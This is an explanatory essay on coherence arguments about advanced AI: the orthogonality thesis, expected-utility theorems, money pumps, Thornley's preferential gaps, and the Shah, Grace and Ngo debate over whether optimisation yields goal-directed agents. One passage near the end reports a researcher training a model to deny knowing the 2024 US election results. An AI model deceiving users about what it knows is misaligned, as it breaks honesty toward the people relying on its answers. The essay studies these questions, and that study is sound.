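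In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use such cases to argue against a strong form of the thesis, which says that almost any goal and level of intelligence can go together in any environment. Their cases don't count against a weak form, which says that almost any such pair can go together in some environment. The weak form is enough to show that a superintelligence with a strange goal is not a contradiction.

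Häggström admits that his defence is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems are worth more and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. His answer assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible, which would be false if the moral realists' hopes came true.

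Müller and Cannon can also point out that humans, the familiar case of general intelligence, often seem to revise even their deepest goals. Dung suggests that people may have fixed drives, such as hunger, beneath their changing aims. Alternatively, reasoning may shape people's final goals, while a separate training process sets an AI's. Either might be right, but both are still conjectures about minds, and neither follows from the definition of intelligence.

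Stuart Armstrong, who commented on Häggström's draft, suggested picturing a machine's successive goals as a path that may eventually settle on one goal. That could be almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but every path leads to the same one if the moral realists are right. There might also be a handful of stable goals, and which one a machine reaches would depend on where it starts. Its builders would then have to start it close enough to a good one.

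## What the money-pump and expected-utility theorems prove

An agent may pursue any goal inconsistently. AI researchers who assume that a capable agent would maximise expected utility usually rely on mathematical results about preferences and bets. In the 2016 MIRI talk *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky summed up the idea by saying that an agent that avoids certain self-defeating actions will behave as if it had a utility function. If a theorem established this, any agent that didn't behave this way could lose something for nothing, however powerful it was.

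### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known of these results comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both (in which case it is indifferent).
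- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would get the same thing, Z, otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when

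Σ p_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × u(o), summed over every outcome o.

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. The theorem is not in doubt, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) provides computer-checked proofs.

To see where the utilities come from, suppose the best thing a woman could win is a house, the worst is nothing, and a car is in between. The axioms imply that there is some chance of the house that she likes exactly as much as getting the car for sure. If that chance is 30 per cent, we can give the house a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0, and the car 0.3. Independence lets us replace the car, wherever it appears in a lottery, with a 30 per cent chance of the house. A ticket with a 50 per cent chance of the car and a 20 per cent chance of the house is then worth a 35 per cent chance of the house (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2), so she prefers it to getting the car for sure. We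 can reduce every lottery to a single number this way. Completeness guarantees that she has an answer to each comparison, and transitivity guarantees that her answers are consistent with one another.

Neither the axioms nor the conclusion involves trades, exploiters or losses. If an agent breaks an axiom, it follows only that no utility function represents its preferences. Whether this harms the agent is a separate question, which people usually answer with money-pump arguments.

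### Paying to go in circles

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than if it had not traded. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction by Yudkowsky, gives an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Suppose she starts in San Francisco, each taxi ride costs $50, and she always cares more about the move than the fare. She rides to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco, having spent $150 to end up where she started. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that an available alternative (staying put) was better in one respect and worse in none.

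But a traveller who knows that only these three rides are on offer can avoid the circle. She can see that if she goes on to San Jose, she will also take the last ride and end up back in San Francisco, $150 poorer. So she stops in Berkeley, which she prefers to San Francisco. She has paid $50 for a move she wanted, and nobody has exploited her.

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that works even on agents who look ahead. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a pump of this kind, which we can adapt to the traveller. She is in San Francisco and knows that a driver will make her three offers, stopping once she accepts one. He will first offer to leave her alone for a dollar, then to take her to San Jose for free, then to take her to Berkeley for free. If she refused the first two offers, she would accept the third, since she prefers Berkeley to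 San Francisco. The second offer is therefore a choice between San Jose and Berkeley, and she would choose San Jose. That makes the first offer a choice between staying in San Francisco for a dollar and going to San Jose for free. She pays the dollar, although she could have stayed for free by refusing all three offers.

The economist Maurice Allais found a less obvious inconsistency. In Arbital's version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Anyone who has both preferences breaks independence, because the chances in the second choice are half those in the first. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u($1m) is greater than 0.9 × u($5m). The second means that 0.45 × u($5m) is greater than 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides makes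 0.9 × u($5m) greater than u($1m), which contradicts the first.

An exploiter can take advantage of this with a switch that sets a man's prize. "Safe" gives him $1 million, and "risky" gives him a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at "safe", and a coin toss will decide whether he gets to play at all. Before the toss, "safe" amounts to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and "risky" to a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to switch to "risky". If he wins the toss, "safe" now means a certain $1 million, so he pays another penny to switch back. The switch is then at "safe" again, and he has lost two pennies.

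If he foresaw this, he would not pay the first penny. But suppose the switch starts at "risky", and the exploiter offers to lock it there for a penny before the toss. The man knows that without the lock he would move it to "safe" if he won the toss, which he now thinks is the worse plan. So he pays for the lock, though he could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, the philosophers Elga and Gustafsson (2026) use the same device against people who avoid bets with unknown odds. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in an unknown mix. A woman prefers to bet on the known urn, whichever colour she is betting on. Someone will draw a ball from each urn and tell her whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on a given colour pays the same from either urn.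 If they differ, a bet on red from the known urn pays exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn does, and vice versa, so she cannot go on favouring the known urn for both colours. She can therefore predict that she will lose at least one of her preferences whatever she hears. If the bet she now favours carries a tiny penalty, she will swap it for the same bet on the other urn after the news. She will pay a little more now to prevent that swap, even though she could refuse it later for free.

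Their argument needs very few assumptions about how she handles unknown odds, but it does assume that her preferences are complete and transitive.

### Beliefs and policies

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a man will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails, he spends $1.30 to get $1 back. He loses because his probabilities for heads and tails add up to 1.3, when they should add up to 1.

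Arbital also gives a harder example. Suppose his price is 60 cents for a ticket on rain, 20 cents for a ticket on both rain and wind, and 70 cents for a ticket on wind that the seller refunds if it stays dry. The first and third prices imply that rain and wind together have a probability of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, so the 20-cent ticket is too cheap. An opponent who buys ten of the 20-cent tickets from him and sells him ten of each of the others gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not there is wind.

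These arguments support the laws of probability, but they concern only beliefs. The traveller in the taxi could assign perfect probabilities to everything and still go in circles.

The complete class theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closer to what Yudkowsky needs. It concerns policies, which are rules for acting on what one observes. Roughly, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. Suppose a stallholder can stock ice cream, which earns 10 in sun and 0 in rain, or a mixture of goods that earns 4 in either, or stale buns that earn 3 in either. Ice cream is best if the chance of rain is below 60 per cent, and the mixture is best if it is above. No belief about the weather makes the buns best, and they are the only dominated choice, because the mixture earns more in both sun and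 rain.

This theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility. But it assumes that each result has a number for how good it is, so it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that AI researchers had spent years citing a theorem that does not exist. The supposed theorem was that any agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined the results that people cited. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and two similar ones, by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, are about representing preferences and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments and a theorem by Richard Cox constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.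 Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

Yudkowsky notes in the Arbital introduction that his demonstrations are only intuitive reasons to think such theorems should exist, not proofs.

Some theorems do link losses to particular axioms, but they assume other axioms. *Money pumping* proves that an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences is immune to one kind of money pump if and only if those preferences also satisfy independence. A reader who disputed Thornley's wording proved a similar result about cycles, for an agent that has a price for every possible move from one state of the world to another. Having such prices already implies complete preferences.

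Completeness requires an agent that prefers neither of two options to be indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot as soon as we add a dollar to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even if we add a dollar to the egg or take one away. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. An agent with such a gap will still choose something if it must, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

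A is the egg, A-minus is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. She prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between A and B and another between A-minus and B. She owns A, and a dealer offers her B for A, then A-minus for B. She has no preference against either trade, so she may make both. If she does, she has the egg but is a dollar poorer, although she could have kept A.

But she doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option if she has already turned down one that she strictly prefers to it. She turned down A when she took the album, and she prefers A to A-minus, so she refuses A-minus and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she never preferred A-minus to the album.

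For an agent with transitive strict preferences and foresight, the rule prevents the loss without ever forcing her to choose something she likes less. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X, which is worse than A, and Y, which is worse than X. Because her strict preferences are transitive, Y is also worse than A, so the rule excludes both. But if she knew which trades were coming and could predict her own choices, she would have seen this earlier and never given up A.

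### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson had published a money-pump defence of completeness the year before. It grants that the pump with two trades is inconclusive, because the agent can simply decline one of them. A cautious owner would refuse the album in the first place, since trading could leave her with A-minus and could not bring her anything she prefers to A. Gustafsson then builds a longer pump that exploits this caution. In terms of the egg and the album, the owner knows that she will get four offers in turn, and that accepting one ends the series:

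1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. But she reasons backwards, starting with offer 4. There she has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so she might take either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album minus $1 and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept the album. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album. She has a gap there too, so she might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2 and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar.

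Thornley's rule would protect her here too, and she can safely refuse every offer. If she had turned down the album, she would not then accept the album minus a dollar, and if she had refused to pay $1, she would not then pay $2.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because he thinks a choice should depend only on the options still available. When offer 4 arrives, she can no longer have the album for free, so the fact that she once could is a sunk cost. If she has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, taking the album and paying the dollar cannot be irrational, so she should allow for the possibility that she will do it.

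Gustafsson's reply is reasonable as a claim about what rationality requires, but much weaker as a prediction of what an agent will do. An agent that reliably follows Thornley's rule keeps the egg for free, whether or not rationality requires it to follow the rule. Gustafsson would have to show that such an agent will abandon the rule, but argues only that abandoning it would not be irrational.

The disagreement over completeness also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the argument for independence assumes both, and the argument for continuity assumes all the rest. The argument against circular preferences doesn't depend on completeness, so it applies to the traveller in the taxi whichever side is right.

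### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Thornley by offering to supply the missing theorem. If an agent has circular preferences, an exploiter can charge it a penny for each trade. If it has a preferential gap between two goods, the exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps the exploiter, since the agent will not object. These two arguments give transitivity and completeness, and the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the proof.

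Thornley replied that the penny argument rules out only cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences. An agent that follows the rule would also object to some of the swaps. Yudkowsky, unconvinced, said that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, because a rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, does not maximise expected utility, and is not dominated.

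Another participant in the discussion proposed a trader in apples and bananas who prefers one basket to another only if it has at least as much of both fruits and more of one. Suppose the trader starts with 5 apples and 5 bananas and swaps them for 3 apples and 8 bananas. Someone then offers 4 apples and 5 bananas. The trader has no preference between this basket and its current one, but refuses the offer under Thornley's rule because the new basket is worse than the original. The trader is clearly not a rock, since it will accept any deal that brings more of one fruit and no less of the other.

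The rule works less well when chance is involved, as another of Thornley's critics pointed out. Suppose a coin decides which choice the owner of the egg and the album will face. On heads she chooses between the egg and the album minus a dollar, and on tails between the album and the egg minus a dollar. She has a gap between the two options in both cases. If she would pay the dollar either way, she has an even chance of each treasure and is certain to lose a dollar. Taking the egg on heads and the album on tails would give her the same chances without the loss. The rule doesn't prevent the loss, because she hasn't turned anything down when she chooses. To be sure of avoiding it, she needs a plan for both results before the coin lands.

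Representing her preferences with more than one utility function makes it clearer how much we have conceded to Yudkowsky. Economists often treat an agent with gaps in her preferences as a committee, in which each member has a utility function and the agent prefers X to Y only if every member does. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) proves a theorem of this form and quotes the economist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

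Suppose one member of her committee values the egg at 10 and the album at 5, and the other has these values reversed. Each dollar she loses subtracts 1 on both scales. Always paying has an expected utility of 6.5 for both members and never paying has 7.5, so they agree to reject always paying. The other two plans are to take the egg whatever happens and to take the album whatever happens. The members disagree about these, but each of the three surviving plans is the best one for some way of averaging the two scales. So if she avoids the loss, an observer who saw only this game could describe her as maximising expected utility.

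Yudkowsky is therefore right about this game, and Thornley is right that she need not have complete preferences. Next week she may play again and average the scales differently, so that no single utility function fits both games. As someone suggested to Thornley, such an agent acts as if it rolled a die before each game to choose its utility function. If she could plan her whole life in advance as one game, the same reasoning would apply to all of it. Nobody can do that, so how much inconsistency remains depends on how far ahead an agent plans.

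### Recent work on incomplete preferences

If a committee needs only one member's support rather than every member's, the agent can compare any two options, but its preferences may not be transitive. With the same two scales, one member likes the egg minus a dollar more than the album, and the other likes the album more than the egg. The committee therefore weakly prefers the egg minus a dollar to the album, and the album to the egg. But no member likes the egg minus a dollar as much as the egg, so transitivity fails. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a wider family of preferences that can violate completeness and transitivity at the same time.

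People's actual choices seem to need a model that allows both incomplete and cyclic preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found signs of both in the same data on choice under uncertainty. Earlier theorists had shown that such a model is coherent in principle, but nobody had yet put one into economists' standard form or tested it against data.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens conclude in *Small amendment arguments* (2025) that when a small improvement fails to settle a choice, this need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably becomes one only if the agent's preferences are complete. If the owner's preferences were complete, she would have to be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar. But she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg, so her preferences would violate transitivity. There is no conflict if she has no preference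 between the egg and the album but is not indifferent between them either.

*Choices without preferences* (2025) calls completeness "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible" and develops an account of rational choice without it. The account covers several habits that psychologists usually treat as errors, including sticking with what one already has and considering sunk costs. This bears on Gustafsson's complaint about Thornley's rule. Considering a lost option may be sensible for someone who cannot rank everything, because it stops a series of arbitrary choices from adding up to a loss, though it looks foolish in someone who can.

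This work shows that an agent with preferential gaps can choose in an orderly and consistent way, so an agent that does not maximise expected utility is not necessarily confused. None of it shows that such gaps are common in powerful agents.

### From possible trades to an actual agent

An agent can be immune to every money pump and still be nothing like an expected utility maximiser. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined immunity and combined it with a further requirement that they call maximal opportunism. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive an ordering of the options and the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, they had to add two more conditions.

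The philosopher Adam Bales wrote in 2023 that he thinks the argument from money pumps to useful predictions about advanced AI fails at three points. The argument requires that every axiom has its own money pump, that advanced systems avoid being exploitable, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

There is no money pump for continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, even one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it does not suffer a sure loss.

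We also learn little from expected utility alone, because we can fit it to any behaviour if we describe the outcomes finely enough. If the traveller lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends her weekends in San Jose, she wants to be in different cities on different days, and her $150 was not wasted. We can call her trip a loss only if we already know what she cares about, and we can't learn that from a theorem about consistency.

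Bales's doubts about whether advanced systems would avoid exploitation partly concern how people will build them, but one example comes from company boards, which often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each person's ranking can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such boards control enormous sums, and outsiders do not routinely take their money through a series of offers.

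Agents with cyclic preferences survive because a money pump needs an operator who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, and controls which offers the agent gets and in what order. Gustafsson's arguments are about whether the preferences are rational, so they require only that such a person is possible. The agent loses money only if such a person actually makes the offers. A powerful agent may be a tempting target, but it can also refuse to trade, or change its mind after the first round of trades.

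A powerful agent can also afford some losses. With a billion dollars and no other income or expenses, the traveller could go round her three cities once a day for about 18,000 years, whereas someone with $300 could do it only twice. An exploiter who could repeat the trick fast enough, or raise the stakes, would ruin either of them, so great wealth is not a complete defence. But the theorems concern only the flaw in an agent's preferences, which need not cause a serious loss of power.

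Removing the flaw would not make the agent safe either. Bales points out that real-life exploitation seldom relies on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters use false information, employers use economic pressure, and states threaten force. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still lose everything to a rival who lied to it or had a larger army.

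## Whether becoming more capable removes inconsistency

An agent that keeps losing money through inconsistent preferences has a reason to change them, and so do the people who build it. Yudkowsky combines this idea with the theorems about exploitation to predict that whatever makes real agents powerful will also remove their most harmful inconsistencies. If he is right, powerful agents will tend to be rational in at least this respect, though no theorem guarantees it.

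### Yudkowsky's two steps

The argument relies on optimisation pressure, meaning any process that removes behaviour that does badly by some standard. Training applies it to an AI system by strengthening actions that earn reward and weakening the rest. Natural selection applies it to animals, and people apply it to themselves when they notice and drop a bad habit.

The first step appears in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, which Yudkowsky had written by 2015. It claims that any agent intelligent enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong and general optimisation pressure. This would happen if every practical method of making such an agent involves a great deal of optimisation, as training a large neural network does, or if the agent starts improving itself once it is capable enough.

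Yudkowsky put the probability of this first claim at 75 per cent. A participant in a later discussion was unsure what the claim meant, but would have put it above 95 per cent because nobody stumbles on a powerful agent. Yudkowsky's example of an exception is a known algorithm running on a vast amount of computing power. But known algorithms are often highly optimised in the ordinary sense. Dijkstra's algorithm, for instance, finds the shortest route through a network with very little wasted work.

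Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the second step of the argument, that strong enough optimization pressure removes any behaviour that is clearly worse than an alternative the agent could easily find. *Agency and Coherence* quotes an example from Yudkowsky, in which an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If training rewards the agent for having apples, it will weaken this habit. A programmer who sees the record of trades may also fix it, or the agent may notice the missing apple itself. Nobody needs to have heard of expected utility for any of this to happen.

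Many small corrections of this kind could make an agent's separate habits consistent, even if nothing inside the agent compares them all. Yudkowsky compares this to arithmetic, where a long chain of careful reasoning ends in a true statement about numbers, although nobody can check each step against every number.

The two steps imply that people who make predictions about advanced AI should not depict an advanced agent making a specific inconsistent choice that they can already see. If we can find a mistake in advance, the agent presumably can too, and it will have removed any that seriously hindered its goals. For example, a plan to bankrupt a superintelligence by selling it taxi rides around three cities assumes that the agent would still make such a mistake.

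The rule still allows advanced agents to make mistakes that we can't predict. Investors think about share prices in a similar way. A share may turn out to be far too expensive, but if everyone could see that its price would fall tomorrow, they would sell it today. An agent that looks consistent to people who know less than it does might still look full of contradictions to a better-informed observer.

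Arbital also warns against relying too heavily on the prediction. A method of building AI safely should not fail catastrophically if an advanced agent turns out to be inconsistent.

### Exceptions that Yudkowsky concedes

Some inconsistencies do no harm. Suppose a man prefers computer wallpaper A to B, B to C, and C to A, but would never spend money or effort to switch. He loses nothing, so removing the inconsistency isn't worth the thought it would take. We might correctly predict that an advanced agent would have such an inconsistency, but we could not use it to make the agent worse off.

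Another exception is an agent whose ability comes from fixed algorithms and great computing power. A chess program searches more positions and plays better when it runs on more computers, even if its rules for evaluating positions stay the same, so an inconsistency in those rules could survive. For this exception to hold, people would also have to stop the agent from modifying itself or building other agents, which Arbital suggests would be the harder part.

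Some kind of training might also make an agent highly capable yet consistently fail to remove one type of inconsistency. For that inconsistency to last, the agent's own attempts to improve itself would have to fail to remove it too. Finally, a better theory than probability theory and expected utility may exist. Advanced agents might then look inconsistent by our standards, though we could not predict how without knowing that theory.

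The exception for harmless inconsistencies may be larger than it sounds. The owner of the egg and the album had incomplete preferences, but could still avoid losing a dollar by following Thornley's rule. Pressure that changes only preferences that lead to losses would leave hers unchanged. So even if Yudkowsky is right that optimisation removes harmful inconsistencies, the resulting agent need not maximise expected utility.

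### Shah's objection

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the fact that expected utility can fit any behaviour to argue that coherence alone tells us nothing about what an agent will do. Take a robot that twitches at random. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets the highest possible score at every moment, so it is a perfect maximiser of U. We can also define a function that is perfectly maximised by a machine that always picks the option labelled "A". So we cannot infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it pursues goals in the sense that worries people. Shah thought that people probably would build AI systems with goals, but the evidence for this has to come from how people build AI and what they want from it.

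One reply was to restrict what counts as an outcome, by treating histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process would distinguish them. Nobody cares whether the robot twitches left then right or right then left, so both patterns belong to one outcome and must have the same utility. No utility function can then favour exactly the twitches the robot made. This works, but it relies on a fact about what optimisers care about, and Shah's point was that the argument needs such facts.

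Another defender replied that training would eliminate a desire to go in circles as surely as it would eliminate going in circles by mistake, because most training grades a system on later results. That is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about results. But this reason depends on how developers train the systems, so it supports Yudkowsky's prediction without showing that mathematics alone implies it.

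### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah had considered only what is logically possible. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, if it makes some behaviour more likely. Inventing a utility function for an agent also doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences.

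Grace imagines an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, which is $1 more than at first, and can only go in the evenings. The assistant may have wanted exactly that series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently each time it compares two offers, it is wasting something it values and has a reason to change.

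Two couples in parked cars illustrate the same point. One couple are happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will drive away once they settle their conflict.

Grace also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose the number of blue balls an agent will trade for a red one wavers between ten and fifteen. The agent is more likely to settle on about twelve than to come to want one particular sequence of trades. It then wants nearly the same things as before but pursues them more effectively, because it wastes less.

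It is unclear how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions that must hold before an agent reforms itself. In the traveller's case, she must detect that her preferences form a circle, and the likely loss must be large enough for her to care about. She must also treat the $150 as a reason to change, rather than conclude that the whole trip was worth the money because each ride was worth its fare. Finally, she must be able to change her preferences. Many people meet the first two conditions and fail the last. An AI's developers could make the change for it, but they would then be fitting its preferences to their own.

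Grace points out that humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the choices that Allais described. The comparison is loose, since engineers can change a program much faster than evolution changes a brain. But humans became the most powerful species on Earth without losing an inconsistency that they can easily understand.

Shah accepted most of this reply, agreeing that the pressure, if strong enough, could turn an agent with weak or conflicting goals into one that pursues goals effectively. But Shah still doubted the earlier step from an agent being intelligent to it having any goals at all.

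### Ngo's doubts about the concept

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questions whether anyone knows what it means for a real agent to be coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe preferences at a single moment between lotteries with known odds, but real agents act over long periods with uncertain information. To apply the axioms to them, we have to decide what their preferences are about, and Ngo finds both obvious answers unsatisfactory.

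If preferences are about the state of the world at one moment, some sensible goals are ruled out. A writer might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough evidence to tell whether she has succeeded. If preferences are instead about whole histories, Shah's construction makes every agent coherent. Strictly speaking, a traveller who returns to where she started is never in the same state as before, because she is older and remembers the journey.

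Ngo did not think Grace's appeal to inner preferences solved this, because nobody can yet say what in a mind counts as a preference without referring back to behaviour. He compared utility to the health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points run out, and we could prove theorems about why it is good to have more of them. Real people also die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

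Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that such theorems would be a great advance if doctors could use them to choose which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought someone who designed an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. He fears people make a similar mistake when they use utility functions to reason about how an AI works internally.

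This is a serious problem for detailed predictions about how an advanced AI will think. It is less serious for Yudkowsky's rule, because optimisation can remove clear losses before anyone has a general definition of coherence. The gym-goer and her assistant's developers can see that she is paying more for less, whatever the assistant's real preferences are.

### Capable minds and consistent tasks

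The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that people become more capable and more self-consistent through different activities. To become more capable of acting in the world, they earn money, befriend powerful people or study. To become more consistent, they go for long walks and reflect on what they have really wanted, or try something very different to see if they like it. These two kinds of activity compete for limited time and thought. Some people spend a lifetime seeking inner harmony and achieve little else.

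1a3orn also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Children and language models both absorb an enormous number of habits from others long before they can examine them. These habits let them act, but are so tangled that neither they nor anyone else can easily inspect them. More training may add new habits without sorting out the old ones.

Another participant answered that completing a task requires coherence, even if having a mind does not. Building a hospital in five years, for example, takes thousands of actions that serve the same end, and a process that changed its goal every five minutes would never finish. The longer and more varied the task, the more closely any process that can complete it must resemble an agent whose goal is to complete it.

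1a3orn found this more plausible, but stressed that it applies to the whole process and not necessarily to a mind within it. A building firm can finish a hospital even if its architects are full of doubts and half of them leave, because the drawings, contracts and inspections still guide the work. An AI agent could likewise get much of its consistency from its instructions, its notes and the tests it has to pass. The same model might pursue the opposite goal just as steadily for its next user. So the completion of longer tasks by AI systems shows that the process as a whole has become more consistent, but not that the model has one lasting goal of its own.

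"Coherence" also covers several abilities that may not develop together, such as finishing a long job and sticking to a story under hostile questioning. A researcher in the same discussion described training a model to deny knowing the results of the 2024 American elections. He expected outsiders to get the results out of it fairly easily, and saw no reason why smarter models would keep the secret better.

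*Contra “Strong Coherence”* goes further and suggests that maximising one fixed utility function may be an unnatural way for intelligent systems to work. Fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people and other mammals value them for their own sake, and value them differently in different situations. Many context-dependent influences also seem to shape the decisions of trained networks.

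A commenter replied that such an agent would still learn to stop its different values from getting in one another's way. A man who loves both dogs and diamonds can plan his spending to avoid wasting money he could have spent on either. He doesn't need an exchange rate between dogs and diamonds that holds in every situation, and may not want one, since adopting one would mean giving up some of what he now cares about. The agent would become more consistent over time but stop well short of a single utility function. Another commenter noted that an agent who refused to become a utility maximiser might still build one. That is possible, but the inconsistent agent would have to be powerful before it could build one.

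### Why no finite agent can be fully coherent

Suppose we ask a capable mathematician, human or machine, how likely a certain theorem is to be true, and the answer is 30 per cent. We then ask how likely it is that both the theorem and a certain lemma are true. The lemma suggests a way to prove the theorem, so the answer is 50 per cent. These answers break a law of probability, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. To avoid the inconsistency, the mathematician would have had to think of every useful lemma before answering the first question. Arbital uses a case like this to show that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any agent with limited computing power.

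Computer scientists can say more exactly how hard it is to keep beliefs coherent. They often represent beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which facts depend directly on which others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. With 300 yes-or-no facts, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many networks allow shortcuts that avoid checking every combination, but no known shortcut works for all of them.

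Even checking for consistency can be just as hard. If an agent is certain of each of a thousand statements, its beliefs are coherent only if all the statements can be true at once. When the statements are logical combinations of simpler ones, deciding whether they can all be true is also NP-hard. A more capable agent could handle larger cases, but it could also hold more beliefs, which would make the problem larger.

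Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI showed in 2016 how beliefs could become coherent gradually. Their algorithm, a logical inductor, gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. As with a Dutch book, we can treat the probabilities as ticket prices and imagine traders, also with limited computing power, who look for mispriced tickets. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

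A logical inductor's probabilities become fully coherent only after infinitely many steps. At any finite time they may contradict one another, and a trader may have made some money from them. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. But it gives one precise meaning, at least for beliefs, to being as consistent as limited thought allows, which Arbital's argument had not made precise.

Bounded optimality applies a similar idea to decisions. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined it in 1995 as a property of the program an agent runs:

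best program = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs l that machine M can run

Here V is the expected value of the results when machine M runs program l in environment E. Suppose a sorting machine gets a new parcel every second. One program sorts each parcel perfectly but takes three seconds, so two parcels in three go past unsorted. Another takes one second and sorts 95 in 100 correctly, though it sometimes sends identical parcels to different places. If these are the only programs the machine can run, the second is bounded-optimal even though it is inconsistent.

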